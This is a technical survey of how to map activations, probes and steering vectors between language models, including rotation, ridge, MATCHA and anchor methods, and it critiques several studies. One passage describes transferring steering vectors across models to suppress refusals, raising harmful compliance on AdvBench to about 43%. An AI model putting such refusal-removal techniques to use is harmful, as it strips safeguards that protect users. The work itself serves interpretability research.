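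MATCHA takes the target model's activations on a prompt and predicts the source model's activations on the same prompt, so that the source model's probe can run on the prediction. Let X be a matrix whose rows are the target model's activations at the last token, one row per layer. The calculation has three steps.

1. Compute a matrix of layer weights, α(X) = softmax(Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √k). Q has one learned row of k numbers for each source layer. X W_K has one such row for each target layer, calculated from the prompt's activations. The softmax turns each row of the result into positive weights that sum to 1.
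2. Mix the target layers by computing α(X) X. If the target model has three layers and a source layer has the weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the mixture for that source layer is 0.2h₁ + 0.7h₂ + 0.1h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the target model's activations.
3. Convert each mixture to the source model's width by multiplying it by a matrix W, then add a correction from a small neural network. This feature map is the same for all layers.

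A row with nearly all its weight on one layer gives nearly the same result as a one-to-one rule, such as matching layers by relative depth. Training adjusts Q, W_K, W and the small network to minimise the squared error between the predicted and actual activations.

Sudakov and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using prompts from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 varied instructions. They tested the maps on 300 further prompts, mainly by retrieval, measuring recall as the share of cases in which the real activation closest to a prediction belongs to the same prompt. They also tested probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions, a task they call hallucination detection. For the relative-depth comparison, they replaced only the learned weights in MATCHA.

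| | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Target model deeper (18 pairs) | Source model deeper (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Recall, MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Probe AUROC, relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Probe AUROC, MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

MATCHA improved recall by 0.09 to 0.12, and its advantage over relative depth was greatest between model families. The gains for the probes were smaller, and when the target model was deeper, the difference of 0.004 was less than the variation between training runs. The best AUROC was a modest 0.693.

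A fixed weighting based on CKA had a recall of 0.544 to 0.634, much worse than relative depth, but this is weak evidence against choosing a single layer by CKA. CKA scores lie between 0 and 1, so unless they are rescaled first, a softmax gives the best layer at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of the worst, and the mixture is close to an average of all layers.

### A band of layers that changes with the prompt

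The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each source layer drew on a band of neighbouring target layers. When the models differed in depth, this band curved away from the proportional line in the middle layers. Maps involving Gemma had a less clear pattern and were less accurate. Keeping only the highest-weighted layer in each row of the weight matrix made retrieval substantially worse, and the full set of weights did better than any reduced set. However, this test favours the full set because the rest of the map was apparently trained with it.

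Another comparison suggests that the gain comes from letting the layer weights vary with the prompt, rather than from the band alone. Sudakov and colleagues trained two versions that used the same weights for every prompt. They measured how many of a prompt's five nearest neighbours stayed the same after mapping, as a share of all the neighbours found before or after. The full method scored 0.422, and the two fixed versions scored 0.368 and 0.340. Relative depth, which uses one layer at a time, averages about 0.386 over the same 42 pairs, so a fixed band did no better than a single well-placed layer.

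The paper interprets this as a sign that the correspondence between layers may depend on the input. But variable weights also make the map more flexible, because they can carry information about the prompt themselves, so better predictions do not prove that the correspondence shifts.

A map that varies with the prompt is less practical for comparing directions, because it gives no single mapped direction whose cosine one could report. It can still be used for steering. Sudakov and colleagues map the target model's activations into the source model's space, add the steering vector there, and use a second map to bring both the edited and unedited activations back. They then add the difference between the two to the target model's layers.

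They used this to suppress refusals. Averaged over the 42 pairs, models gave harmful answers to about 43% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set with MATCHA and 31% with relative depth. A plain neural network with no explicit layer map reached about 45%, although it was worse than MATCHA at retrieval. Evidently, a steering effect can transfer without an accurate layer map.

### Do models align best in the middle or near the output?

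All these rules assume that the two models have a usable match at the chosen depth. *Ventriloquist LLMs* suggests that this is true only near the final layers. The study fitted linear maps at several depths between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32. Each map used about 1.55 million token pairs from 4,000 MMLU questions. The receiving model's output layer then turned the mapped activations into text on 100 other questions.

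| Depth | Qwen activations, Llama output layer | Llama activations, Qwen output layer |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one half and three quarters | 0% correct | 0% correct |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

The two scores at the last layer equal those of Qwen and Llama on their own. At the first three depths, the output consisted of fragments of rare words. The paper concludes that linear compatibility is a property of the output stage and is not evidence of shared reasoning. It also states that the maps at intermediate layers fit the training pairs to machine precision. With 1.55 million pairs and only a few thousand parameters per output coordinate, that figure more likely reflects how accurately the equations were solved than how well the maps predict.

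Researchers who compared separately trained monolingual models found the best alignment in the middle layers, but Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers matched across models about as well as early and late ones.

The studies' different measures could explain much of this disagreement, though this is an inference and none of the studies tested it. A model's output layer is trained to decode final-layer activations. If a mapped layer 16 activation skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the output layer, the result may be nonsense even if the map is perfect, because the model's own layer 16 activation might also produce nonsense there. Passing the receiving model's own middle-layer activations through the same output layer would be a control for this. A fairer test of the map would insert the mapped activation at layer 16 and let the remaining layers run.

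Nearest-neighbour retrieval has the opposite weakness. It tests only whether an activation is closer to the right text than to other texts, which can be true even when the activation is too inaccurate for the rest of the model to use. Retrieval can therefore succeed at the middle layers even when generation fails there.

The choice of models could also matter. Qwen and Llama share many tokens, and in both studies the models' last layers prepare to predict the next token. Monolingual models in different languages predict different words, so their final activations are less likely to be similar, though their middle layers could still represent similar meanings. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English texts and another the German translations, the models' layers matched less closely overall, but middle layers still resembled each other more than they resembled early or late ones.

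Researchers can therefore still use the middle of the network for concept directions, despite the late-layer result. They should, however, test a map at the layer where they intend to use it, since good text from the final layer is weak evidence that a steering vector will work at half depth.

### How a wrong layer imitates orthogonality

The direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer. Suppose that, in shared coordinates, model A represents a concept along (1, 0) at layer 10 and along (0, 1) at layer 20. Model B goes through the same change in half as many layers, so it uses (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 10. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions at layer 10 is 0, as if they represented the concept in unrelated ways, but it is 1 between layer 10 of A and layer 5 of B.

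Something similar can happen within one model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using translations of the same harmful and harmless requests. The directions come from one model, so their raw cosines are meaningful. At layer 30, the extraction layer, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with English, which looks like a completely separate representation.

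Ivanova then computed the cosines at every layer and at the last five token positions. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. She concludes that the model encodes a refusal signal in these languages at a different depth from the layer chosen for English. A rule based on layer counts could not have predicted this shift, because all the directions came from one model and the layer numbers already matched.

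Noise could also have contributed to the low value at layer 30. The silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are better separated, was 0.356 for harmful and harmless requests in English but 0.046 in Bashkir. A direction between two groups that overlap this much may be unreliable. A split-half reliability check on the Bashkir prompts, at layer 30 and at the later layers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

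Researchers comparing different models can check for the same problem by computing cosines for a range of layer pairs around the chosen one. If the cosine is near 0 at the chosen pair but clearly higher at several neighbouring pairs, the layers were probably mismatched. A cosine near 0 at every pair tested is stronger evidence that the directions differ, provided that the map works and both directions are reliable.

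### Choosing layers without inflating the cosine

Searching many layers and reporting only the highest cosine creates the opposite error, because it can make unrelated directions look moderately similar. A 28-layer and a 32-layer model have 28 × 32 = 896 possible layer pairs. If the two directions are unrelated and their cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of 896 independent values would average about 0.32. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are far fewer independent values, but even the largest of 50 would average about 0.22. Ivanova's scan carries the same risk. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so five positions at each layer give 240 cosines per pair of languages, and some peak would appear even without a shared signal. Agreement over several adjacent layers is more convincing than a single high value, though the similarity of neighbouring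 layers can also broaden a chance peak.

The simplest remedy is to choose the rule for pairing layers before looking at any cosines, for example by using relative depth throughout. If that is too crude, a researcher studying refusal could find the layer pair with the highest average cosine for other concepts, such as sentiment, formality and truthfulness, and report the cosine for refusal at that pair alone. This removes the selection error for refusal, but it assumes that the concepts emerge at similar depths. If refusal peaks later, as it seems to in Bashkir, the result will be too low.

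A researcher can also split the prompts for one concept, using one half to choose the layer pair and the other to compute the cosine. This prevents sampling noise in the first half from inflating the cosine. But two unrelated directions may happen to line up at some layer pair regardless of which prompts are used, and they would then line up in the second half too. Using separate concepts to choose the layer pair protects against this error as well.

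Another option is to choose each model's layer by how well its own direction works on validation data, without using the cosine between models. Sudakov and colleagues do this for refusal. They select the source model's steering layer on one set of prompts, keep that layer fixed when they transfer the vector to another model, and measure the effect on three other datasets. To compare native directions, one would run the same procedure separately in each model. The two chosen layers may then lie at quite different relative depths, so it helps to report the cosine at both the proportional pair and the selected pair.

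## Fitting a map between two models

Even after a researcher has matched the texts, token positions and layers, the two models' activations lie in different coordinate systems. To map between them, the researcher records pairs of activations, one from each model for the same text, and finds a matrix that approximately converts the source model's activations into the target model's. The same matrix can then convert a concept direction from the source model into a direction in the target model.

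### From paired texts to a mapped direction

1. Run the same n texts through both models and record one activation per text in each.
2. Set some of the texts aside for testing. Prompts about the concept to be transferred should also stay out of the fit, since an overfitted map could otherwise reproduce the target's direction from memory.
3. Compute each model's mean activation over the fitting texts, μ_A for the source and μ_B for the target, and subtract it from that model's activations.
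4. Find the matrix M that brings M(h_A − μ_A) as close as possible to h_B − μ_B.
5. Apply the map to the texts set aside and compare the predictions with the target model's real activations.
6. Multiply the source direction v_A by M. The mapped direction Mv_A lies in the target model's space, so its cosine with the native direction v_B is meaningful.

The usual score in step 5 is R², which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the real activations from their mean. A perfect map scores 1, a map that always predicts the mean activation scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

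Murphy and Brostow fit their map on pairs of vectors rather than pairs of activations, where each vector pushes a model towards one word. They keep words with the same stem together in either the fitting set or the test set, so that a map fitted on "run" doesn't get credit for "running".

### The rotation map

Write the centred source activations as the columns of a matrix X and the matching target activations as the columns of Y, and suppose for now that both models have the same width. The rotation map consists of an orthogonal matrix R and a positive number s that minimise

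‖Y − sRX‖² = ‖Y‖² − 2s⟨Y, RX⟩ + s²‖X‖²

Here ‖Y‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Y, and ⟨Y, RX⟩ is the sum of the dot products between each real target activation and its rotated partner. The last term does not contain R, because a rotation leaves lengths unchanged. The best R therefore maximizes ⟨Y, RX⟩. Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution.

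1. Compute the cross-covariance matrix C = YXᵀ.
2. Take its singular value decomposition, C = UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the source space, the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the target space, and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal.
3. Substitute this into the sum of dot products, which becomes σ₁(u₁ · Rv₁) + σ₂(u₂ · Rv₂) + …
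4. Each bracket is a dot product of two unit vectors, so it cannot exceed 1. All the brackets equal 1 when R sends every vᵢ to uᵢ, and the matrix that does so is R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose four texts have the centred source activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the centred target activations (0, 4), (0, −4), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The cross-covariance matrix has the rows (0, −4) and (16, 0), and its singular values are 16 and 4. The solution R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. The source direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) in the target, and the scale s is 2. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same centring and decomposition to line up activations for other languages with those for English.

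Two common ways to set the scale are minimising the squared error, which gives s = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / ‖X‖², and matching the overall spread of the two sets, which gives s = ‖Y‖ / ‖X‖. If c is the overall cosine between the real and rotated activations, ⟨Y, RX⟩ / (‖Y‖ ‖X‖), then the least-squares scale equals c times the spread-matching scale. It therefore shrinks the predictions towards the mean whenever the fit is imperfect, but it has the higher R², c² compared with 2c − 1. With c = 0.4, these values are 0.16 and −0.20, although both maps give every mapped vector the same direction. The scale changes a steering vector's strength but not its cosine with any other vector.

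When the widths differ, R is rectangular. If the target is wider, R has perpendicular unit columns and maps the whole source space into the target space, preserving all angles. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses such matrices to align models of unequal width. If the target is narrower, as when a direction goes from a model with 4,096 coordinates to one with 3,584, R has to discard 512 dimensions. The length of Rv relative to v is then worth reporting, because if most of the direction was in the discarded dimensions, the cosine describes only the small part that remains.

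The number of texts also limits the map. After centring, n texts can determine at most n − 1 of the pairs (vᵢ, uᵢ). With 500 texts and thousands of coordinates, the software fills in the remaining pairs arbitrarily, so the matrix looks like a complete rotation even though the data determine only part of it.

### The affine map

An affine map drops the restriction to rotations. It predicts h_B as Mh_A + b, where M can be any matrix and b is a constant vector. Ridge regression, the usual method for fitting it, minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M:

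‖Y − MX‖² + λ‖M‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives −(Y − MX)Xᵀ + λM = 0, and therefore

M = YXᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, with b = μ_B − Mμ_A

The first factor, YXᵀ, is the cross-covariance matrix from the rotation map. The second rescales each direction of the source space according to how much the source activations vary along it. Without the penalty, infinitely many matrices would fit the data perfectly when there are fewer texts than coordinates. The penalty multiplies the coefficient for each main direction of variation by g / (g + λ), where g is the total squared variation of the source activations along that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with g = 9 keeps 90% of its coefficient and one with g = 0.1 keeps about 9%. If the source activations don't vary along a direction in the fitting texts, this map sends that direction to zero, whereas a rotation into a space with at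 least as many dimensions preserves its length.

The constant b has no effect on a concept direction, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another:

(Mh₁ + b) − (Mh₂ + b) = M(h₁ − h₂)

However, leaving the constant out of the fit can change M itself. Suppose each model has one coordinate, and two texts have the values 10 and 11 in the source model and 0 and 1 in the target. A line fitted with a constant has slope 1, but a line forced through zero has slope 11/221, or about 0.05, and would shrink every direction about twentyfold. In several thousand dimensions, the same error can also change where the direction points. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits a ridge map with λ = 1.0 and multiplies the source direction by it, with no constant in either formula. Omitting the constant is safe when the activations have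 been centred beforehand.

An affine map will nearly always fit the training pairs better than a rotation, but the improvement is harder to interpret. The coordinates of an RMSNorm model are arbitrary only up to a rotation and one overall scale, so if two such models differ by an uneven stretch, their geometry really is different. An affine map corrects for that difference, so a high cosine after an affine fit is weaker evidence of shared geometry than the same cosine after a rotation.

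### Steering vectors and probes transform differently

Adding a steering vector v in the source model changes h_A to h_A + v. The map sends the result to Mh_A + Mv + b, so the corresponding steering vector in the target model is Mv.

A probe works the other way round. It computes a score w · h_A, and its counterpart w′ in the target model should give the same score for the matching activation, apart from a constant. If M is invertible, h_A equals M⁻¹(h_B − b). The score then depends on h_B through w · M⁻¹h_B, which gives

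w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w

Take a map that stretches the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, M = diag(10, 1). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because its weight on the first coordinate has to shrink to compensate for the larger values there. The source model used one vector for both purposes, but the two results have a cosine of

(10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / (√101 × √1.01) = 2 / 10.1 ≈ 0.20

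For a rotation, (R⁻¹)ᵀ equals R. With a scale s, the two rules give sRv and (1/s)Rw, which differ only in length. A researcher can therefore ignore the distinction only when the map is a rotation.

A ridge map between models of different widths has no inverse, so to transfer a probe, one fits a second map from target to source and multiplies the probe by that map's transpose. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model and uses them to transfer probes and steering vectors, but only within the Pythia and Gemma-2 families.

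*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters for detecting concepts across Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The score was the transferred direction's AUROC above chance, divided by that of the target model's own direction, in 12 combinations of source, target and concept. Probes transferred with the correct rule scored between 0.81 and 0.91 in all 12. With the rule for steering vectors, the same probes failed in all four combinations with Gemma as the target, scoring 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 and 0.17. A rotation scored 0.80 to 0.95 in ten combinations and was clearly worse only for sentiment transferred into Gemma, where it scored 0.57 and 0.76. A map into a space with a few strongly stretched directions would produce this pattern, as in the two-coordinate example, but that explanation is an inference.

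The paper also tested a range of source directions between a trained probe and the difference of means. Directions near the probe end kept about 0.8 to 1.0 of the native score. At the difference-of-means end, detection failed in every pair that included Gemma. Anyone who wants to use a difference-of-means vector as a detector in another model should therefore test how well it detects the concept there.

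### Plato's Key: one swapped state in 20 pairs of models

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rotation carries information that another model can use. The title refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality. The study used 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, to form 20 donor-recipient pairs.

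A recipient that reads "The capital of Germany is" continues with "Berlin". The researchers take the donor's activation at the word "France", rotate and scale it, and put it in place of the recipient's activation at "Germany", in one layer and at one token position. The swap counts as a success if the recipient now answers "Paris". The mapped activation is

μ_B + sR(h_A − μ_A)

with R from the singular value decomposition and s from matching the spread. Each fit used fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, out of 8,800 facts about 16 relations such as capitals and authors. No subject appeared in both the fitting and the test set. The researchers chose the layers on a separate validation set.

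The median success rate was 41% (range 34% to 46%). Swapping in the recipient's own activation for "France" gave a median of only 55%, so part of the shortfall comes from the swap and not from the map. Controls, including random rotations and rotations fitted on shuffled pairs, reached at most 2.2%.

Dividing each pair's result by the recipient's own result gives a version of the transfer ratio for single states. For the 11 pairs from different families, this ratio ranges from 0.61 (Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B) to 0.81. The five pairs within the Qwen2.5 family do no better, at 0.60 to 0.69, while pairs within the Llama and Gemma families reach 0.74 to 0.93. At least on this task, transfer is not always easier between models from the same developer.

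Cheng and colleagues compared the rotation with six other maps fitted for the same pairs.

| Map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 pairs | 13 | 3 |
| Whitened rotation (evens out the variation in every direction first) | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
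| Wasserstein Procrustes (must also work out which states belong together) | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The rows for ridge regression suggest that its main fault was shrinkage, because rescaling the output removed most of the disadvantage. The results for the least-squares scale support this explanation. It uses the same rotation and by construction has a lower squared error on the fitting data, yet it was significantly worse in 13 pairs and better in none. Giving the recipient model an activation of normal size evidently matters more than minimizing the average error.

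They also chained two rotations, from model A to model B and from B to C. The chain kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of a rotation fitted directly from A to C. If each pair of models shared a different set of features, the detour through B would probably lose more accuracy. They then fitted rotations using only each model's top 256 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. These rotations kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, so much of the transferable information is in a small part of the space, though about a quarter of the accuracy depends on the rest.

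The rotated states also recovered 18% of the facts that the recipient stored but failed to recall. These results all concern the identity of an entity, such as France, at a single token. A direction for a concept such as sycophancy is an average over many texts and may not transfer as well.

### Separately trained monolingual models

The models in *Plato's Key* were probably trained on much of the same web text, which could explain why a rotation works so well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) removed that overlap by using the Goldfish models, which share an architecture but are each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and training texts. An audit of the training data for the nine main languages found at most 0.1% English in the non-English sets.

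For each of the 36 language pairs, they fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 more. Retrieval here is the share of predictions that lie closest to the correct translation, the same measure as MATCHA's recall.

| Map, final layer | Retrieval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.689 |
| Affine (ridge) | 0.814 | 0.439 |
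| Small neural network | 0.809 | 0.456 |

The affine map had a much lower error but worse retrieval. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the map reduces error by rescaling some directions more than others, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on. They also found that most of the error left by the rotation lay outside the target model's main directions of variation and was spread over many dimensions.

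They then used the rotations, without refitting, to patch an English model's activation for a country into another model that was reading a question about a different country's capital. The rotations had been fitted on whole sentences from news and other sources, so both the task and the token position were new. The patch made the answer for the patched-in country more likely in 66 to 85% of cases across five target languages, compared with 76 to 98% for the target model's own activation and about 50% for random vectors with the same statistics. Unrotated English activations did worse than chance. The affine map again did worse than the rotation.

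This is an easier test than the one in *Plato's Key*, since the donor's answer only had to become more likely, not appear in the output. The patch also covered the country token in every layer from a starting layer to the last, and the researchers chose the starting layer that gave the clearest result for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the rotation between English and German still beat the random control on all seven relations they tried, although only the four larger sets gave clearly separate intervals. The models have only 125 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues measured the similarity of representations in five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups, but did not fit a rotation between them.

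### A study in which ridge fits and rotation does not

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, reached the opposite conclusion about rotations. They paired five teachers (Llama-3 70B and 8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2 9B and Granite-8B) with four smaller students (Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3-mini). For each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they recorded each model's activation at the last token and scaled it to unit length. They fitted a linear map from teacher to student on 70% of the questions by ridge regression (λ = 0.1, with an intercept) and computed R² on the rest. They did the same for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

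The paper gives two sets of R² values that do not obviously agree. The text reports means of about 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on GSM8K across all pairs and layer combinations, with a best TruthfulQA value of at least 0.62 for every pair. The tables give 0.343 and 0.256, but only for one layer combination, at 75% depth in both models. Both TruthfulQA means can be correct if the other 15 combinations average about 0.51. The number of texts may also contribute to the difference, because the same value, 0.343, came from a later test that fitted each map on only 200 questions. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), repeats the 0.50 figure but reports 0.299 from its own check between Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. For a single layer pair chosen in advance, roughly 0.3 seems a better expectation than 0.5. The original paper also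 describes 19 of its pairs as cross-family, but the correct number is 17.

At 75% depth, a rotation scored −0.557 on TruthfulQA and −1.290 on GSM8K. Ridge maps fitted on shuffled pairs scored −0.274 and −0.218. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models' spaces are compatible under affine maps but not under rotations.

For the behavioural test, they took questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not, and mixed the ridge-mapped teacher activation into the student's own:

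(1 − α) × student activation + α × mapped activation, rescaled to the student's length

On TruthfulQA, the best setting corrected between 14.0% (Gemma-2 9B to Llama-3.2 1B) and 50.0% (Granite-8B to Phi-3-mini) of the answers, with a mean of 25.2%. On GSM8K, the range was 8.5% to 43.3%, with a mean of 25.5%. Phi-3-mini had the highest peak of any student on TruthfulQA but the lowest on GSM8K. α had to be small on GSM8K, where the best value was almost always 0.25 and values of 0.8 or above corrected no answers.

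These rates probably overestimate transfer. Each is the maximum over 16 layer combinations and eight values of α, apparently selected on the same questions used to calculate the rate. The paper has a shuffled control for R² but none for the correction rates, so it is unclear how many wrong answers a random perturbation of the same size would have corrected.

R² was almost uncorrelated with the correction rate (−0.071). Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that pointing in the right direction matters more than explaining variance. They may be right, but 20 pairs are too few to establish it. If the correlation is over those pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.38. The best R² values also differ too little between pairs (0.62 to 0.68) to predict much.

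### Why the rotation fails in one study and works in two

No experiment has yet tested the reasons for this disagreement, so what follows is inference from the published methods.

The choice of measure probably explains much of this difference. Armstrong and colleagues judged the rotation by R² alone and used only ridge maps to change the students' answers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the rotation had the larger error but did better on retrieval and patching. In *Plato's Key*, the scale with the lower squared error gave worse transfer. A rotation with a negative R² may therefore still work.

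The shuffled ridge map is also the wrong baseline for a rotation. Ridge regression can shrink its predictions towards the mean when there is no relationship to fit, which keeps its R² fairly close to 0. A rotation can't shrink its predictions, so if the mapped and real activations have the same spread but are unrelated, R² is −1. With equal spread, a score of −0.557 would correspond to an overall cosine of about 0.22. The proper control is a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs, which *Plato's Key* includes.

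Missing scale and centring could lower the score further. Armstrong and colleagues describe a rotation with no scale, and they mention no centring for it, whereas their ridge map has a constant. Dividing every activation by its length does not make up for this. Unit-length activations that share a large common component vary little around their mean, and two models can differ in how large that component is. If the mapped activations have k times the spread of the real ones, then

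R² = 2kc − k²

even when the means match perfectly. With k = 1.4 and c = 0.3, R² is −1.12. The right scale alone would raise it to 0.09, without changing a single direction. But Zhou and colleagues' formula has no centring or scale either, and their rotation worked. Their models share an architecture and a width, which may have kept the means and spreads similar.

The amount of fitting data also differed. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their TruthfulQA maps on 571 questions, while the student models have 1,536 to 3,072 coordinates. The data could therefore determine at most 571 dimensions of each rotation, and the remaining dimensions were arbitrary and would add error on new questions. Ridge regression avoids this by mapping components absent from the fitting data to zero. Zhou and colleagues had about 4,000 sentences for 768 coordinates, and *Plato's Key* had up to 5,000 facts.

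Someone could settle most of this by refitting Armstrong and colleagues' rotations with centring, a matched spread and several thousand texts, and then using them to correct answers. Until then, the behavioural evidence favours a centred rotation with one global scale as the default for mapping concept directions, with a ridge map as a check. If the two maps give very different directions, the result depends on an assumption about the map as well as on the models.

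### Maps fitted on one kind of text

Armstrong and colleagues also fitted ridge maps on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K and applied them to 100 questions from the other test. The maps failed in both directions for all 20 model pairs. Mean R² fell from 0.343 to −3.831 when maps fitted on TruthfulQA were applied to GSM8K, and from 0.256 to −1.729 in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and arithmetic reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, and that a map must be fitted on data from the domain in which it will be used.

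The advice is sound, but the R² values do not show orthogonality. Predictions with the right mean and spread would give an R² of −1 if they were orthogonal to the truth, and −3 if they pointed in exactly the opposite direction. The lowest value, −8.170, requires predictions that are far too large or centred in the wrong place.

A misplaced mean is a likely cause. The constant in an affine map comes from the fitting texts. If arithmetic questions shift both models' average activations and the map predicts the target's shift wrongly, every prediction has the same error, and R² divides it by the variation within the new domain. An offset twice as long as the typical distance from the mean would by itself lower R² by 4. The results for each student support this reading:

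| Student | TruthfulQA map on GSM8K, range over five teachers | GSM8K map on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −2.85 to −2.39 | −1.19 to −1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −8.17 to −7.87 | −3.23 to −2.91 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −3.06 to −2.51 | −1.31 to −1.12 |
| Phi-3-mini | −1.93 to −1.81 | −1.67 to −1.49 |

The teacher hardly affects the result, and Qwen's values are very low with all five teachers. Small variation in Qwen's activations around their mean would explain this. If the cause were a mismatch between the geometry of two particular models, the results would probably differ more between teachers.

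The constant cancels for a concept direction, so a map whose R² collapses on new texts could still transfer the direction reasonably well. Subtracting each model's mean on the new texts before computing R² would help check this. Zhou and colleagues' rotations still worked when the texts changed from whole sentences to country names, so not every map depends on its domain. But a matrix fitted on 200 questions about misconceptions contains no information about source directions that vary only in arithmetic, and centring cannot add it. The fitting texts should therefore be varied enough to include the kind of prompt the concept direction comes from, such as chat requests if the concept is refusal, but leave out the concept's own examples.

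## Comparing directions without a fitted map: anchors, similarity tables, vocabulary and shared dictionaries

The direction a fitted map produces depends partly on whether the researcher allowed only rotations or any linear map. Four other methods avoid that choice by describing each direction in terms of how it relates to something both models share.

| Method | What describes a direction | Does it give a steering vector for the target model? |
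|---|---|---|
| Anchor prompts | Its similarity to each prompt in a fixed set | Yes |
| Similarity table | Its cosines with other directions in the same model | No |
| Vocabulary | The amount it adds to each token's score | Not directly |
| Shared dictionary | The learned features it most resembles | Yes |

### Anchor prompts

In 2023, Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which replace an activation's coordinates with its cosine similarities to the activations of a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width. Rotating or rescaling a model's activation space changes the text's activation and the anchors' activations in the same way, so the list stays the same.

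Kim and Han extend the idea from texts to concept directions. They run 300 anchor prompts through each model and record the last token's activation at one layer. Let μ be the mean of these activations. Let Z be a matrix with one row per anchor, containing the anchor's activation minus μ, scaled to length 1. If norm(x) stands for x divided by its length, the anchor coordinates are

- Z norm(h − μ) for a text with activation h
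- Z norm(v) for a concept direction v

The second formula does not subtract μ, because v is already a difference between activations. In a rotated copy of the model, Z becomes ZRᵀ and v becomes Rv, so the product is unchanged: ZRᵀRv = Zv.

To carry a concept to a new model B, Kim and Han average the anchor coordinates of its direction over several source models. They then multiply the average, c, by the transpose of the new model's anchor matrix:

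mapped direction = Z_Bᵀ c

The result is a weighted sum of model B's own anchor activations, with more weight on the anchors that the source directions point towards. Model B only has to process the 300 anchors, so it needs no labelled examples of the concept.

This back-projection does not undo the projection. If the source and target were the same model, it would return ZᵀZv instead of v (apart from length), and ZᵀZ stretches the directions along which the anchors vary most. For ZᵀZ = diag(9, 1), the direction (1, 1) comes back as (9, 1), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the original. The mapped direction also lies in the span of the centred anchors. With 300 anchors, the span covers at most 299 of Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions. Any part of a concept along which the anchors do not vary is lost.

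### What the cosine of 0.79 measures

The average cosines in the first section cover ten concepts. They are 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.19 between those models and Gemma. Averaging Kim and Han's pairwise values for each concept shows how much the cosine varies between concepts.

| Concept | Source of the positive and negative texts | Six pairs without Gemma | Four pairs with Gemma |
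|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Different datasets | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | Same dataset | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | Different datasets | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Emotion (anger or joy) | Same dataset | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | Same dataset | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Factual questions | Different datasets | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | Same dataset | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Racial bias | Same dataset | 0.68 | 0.20 |
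| Gender bias | Same dataset | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Scientific reasoning | Different datasets | 0.57 | −0.08 |

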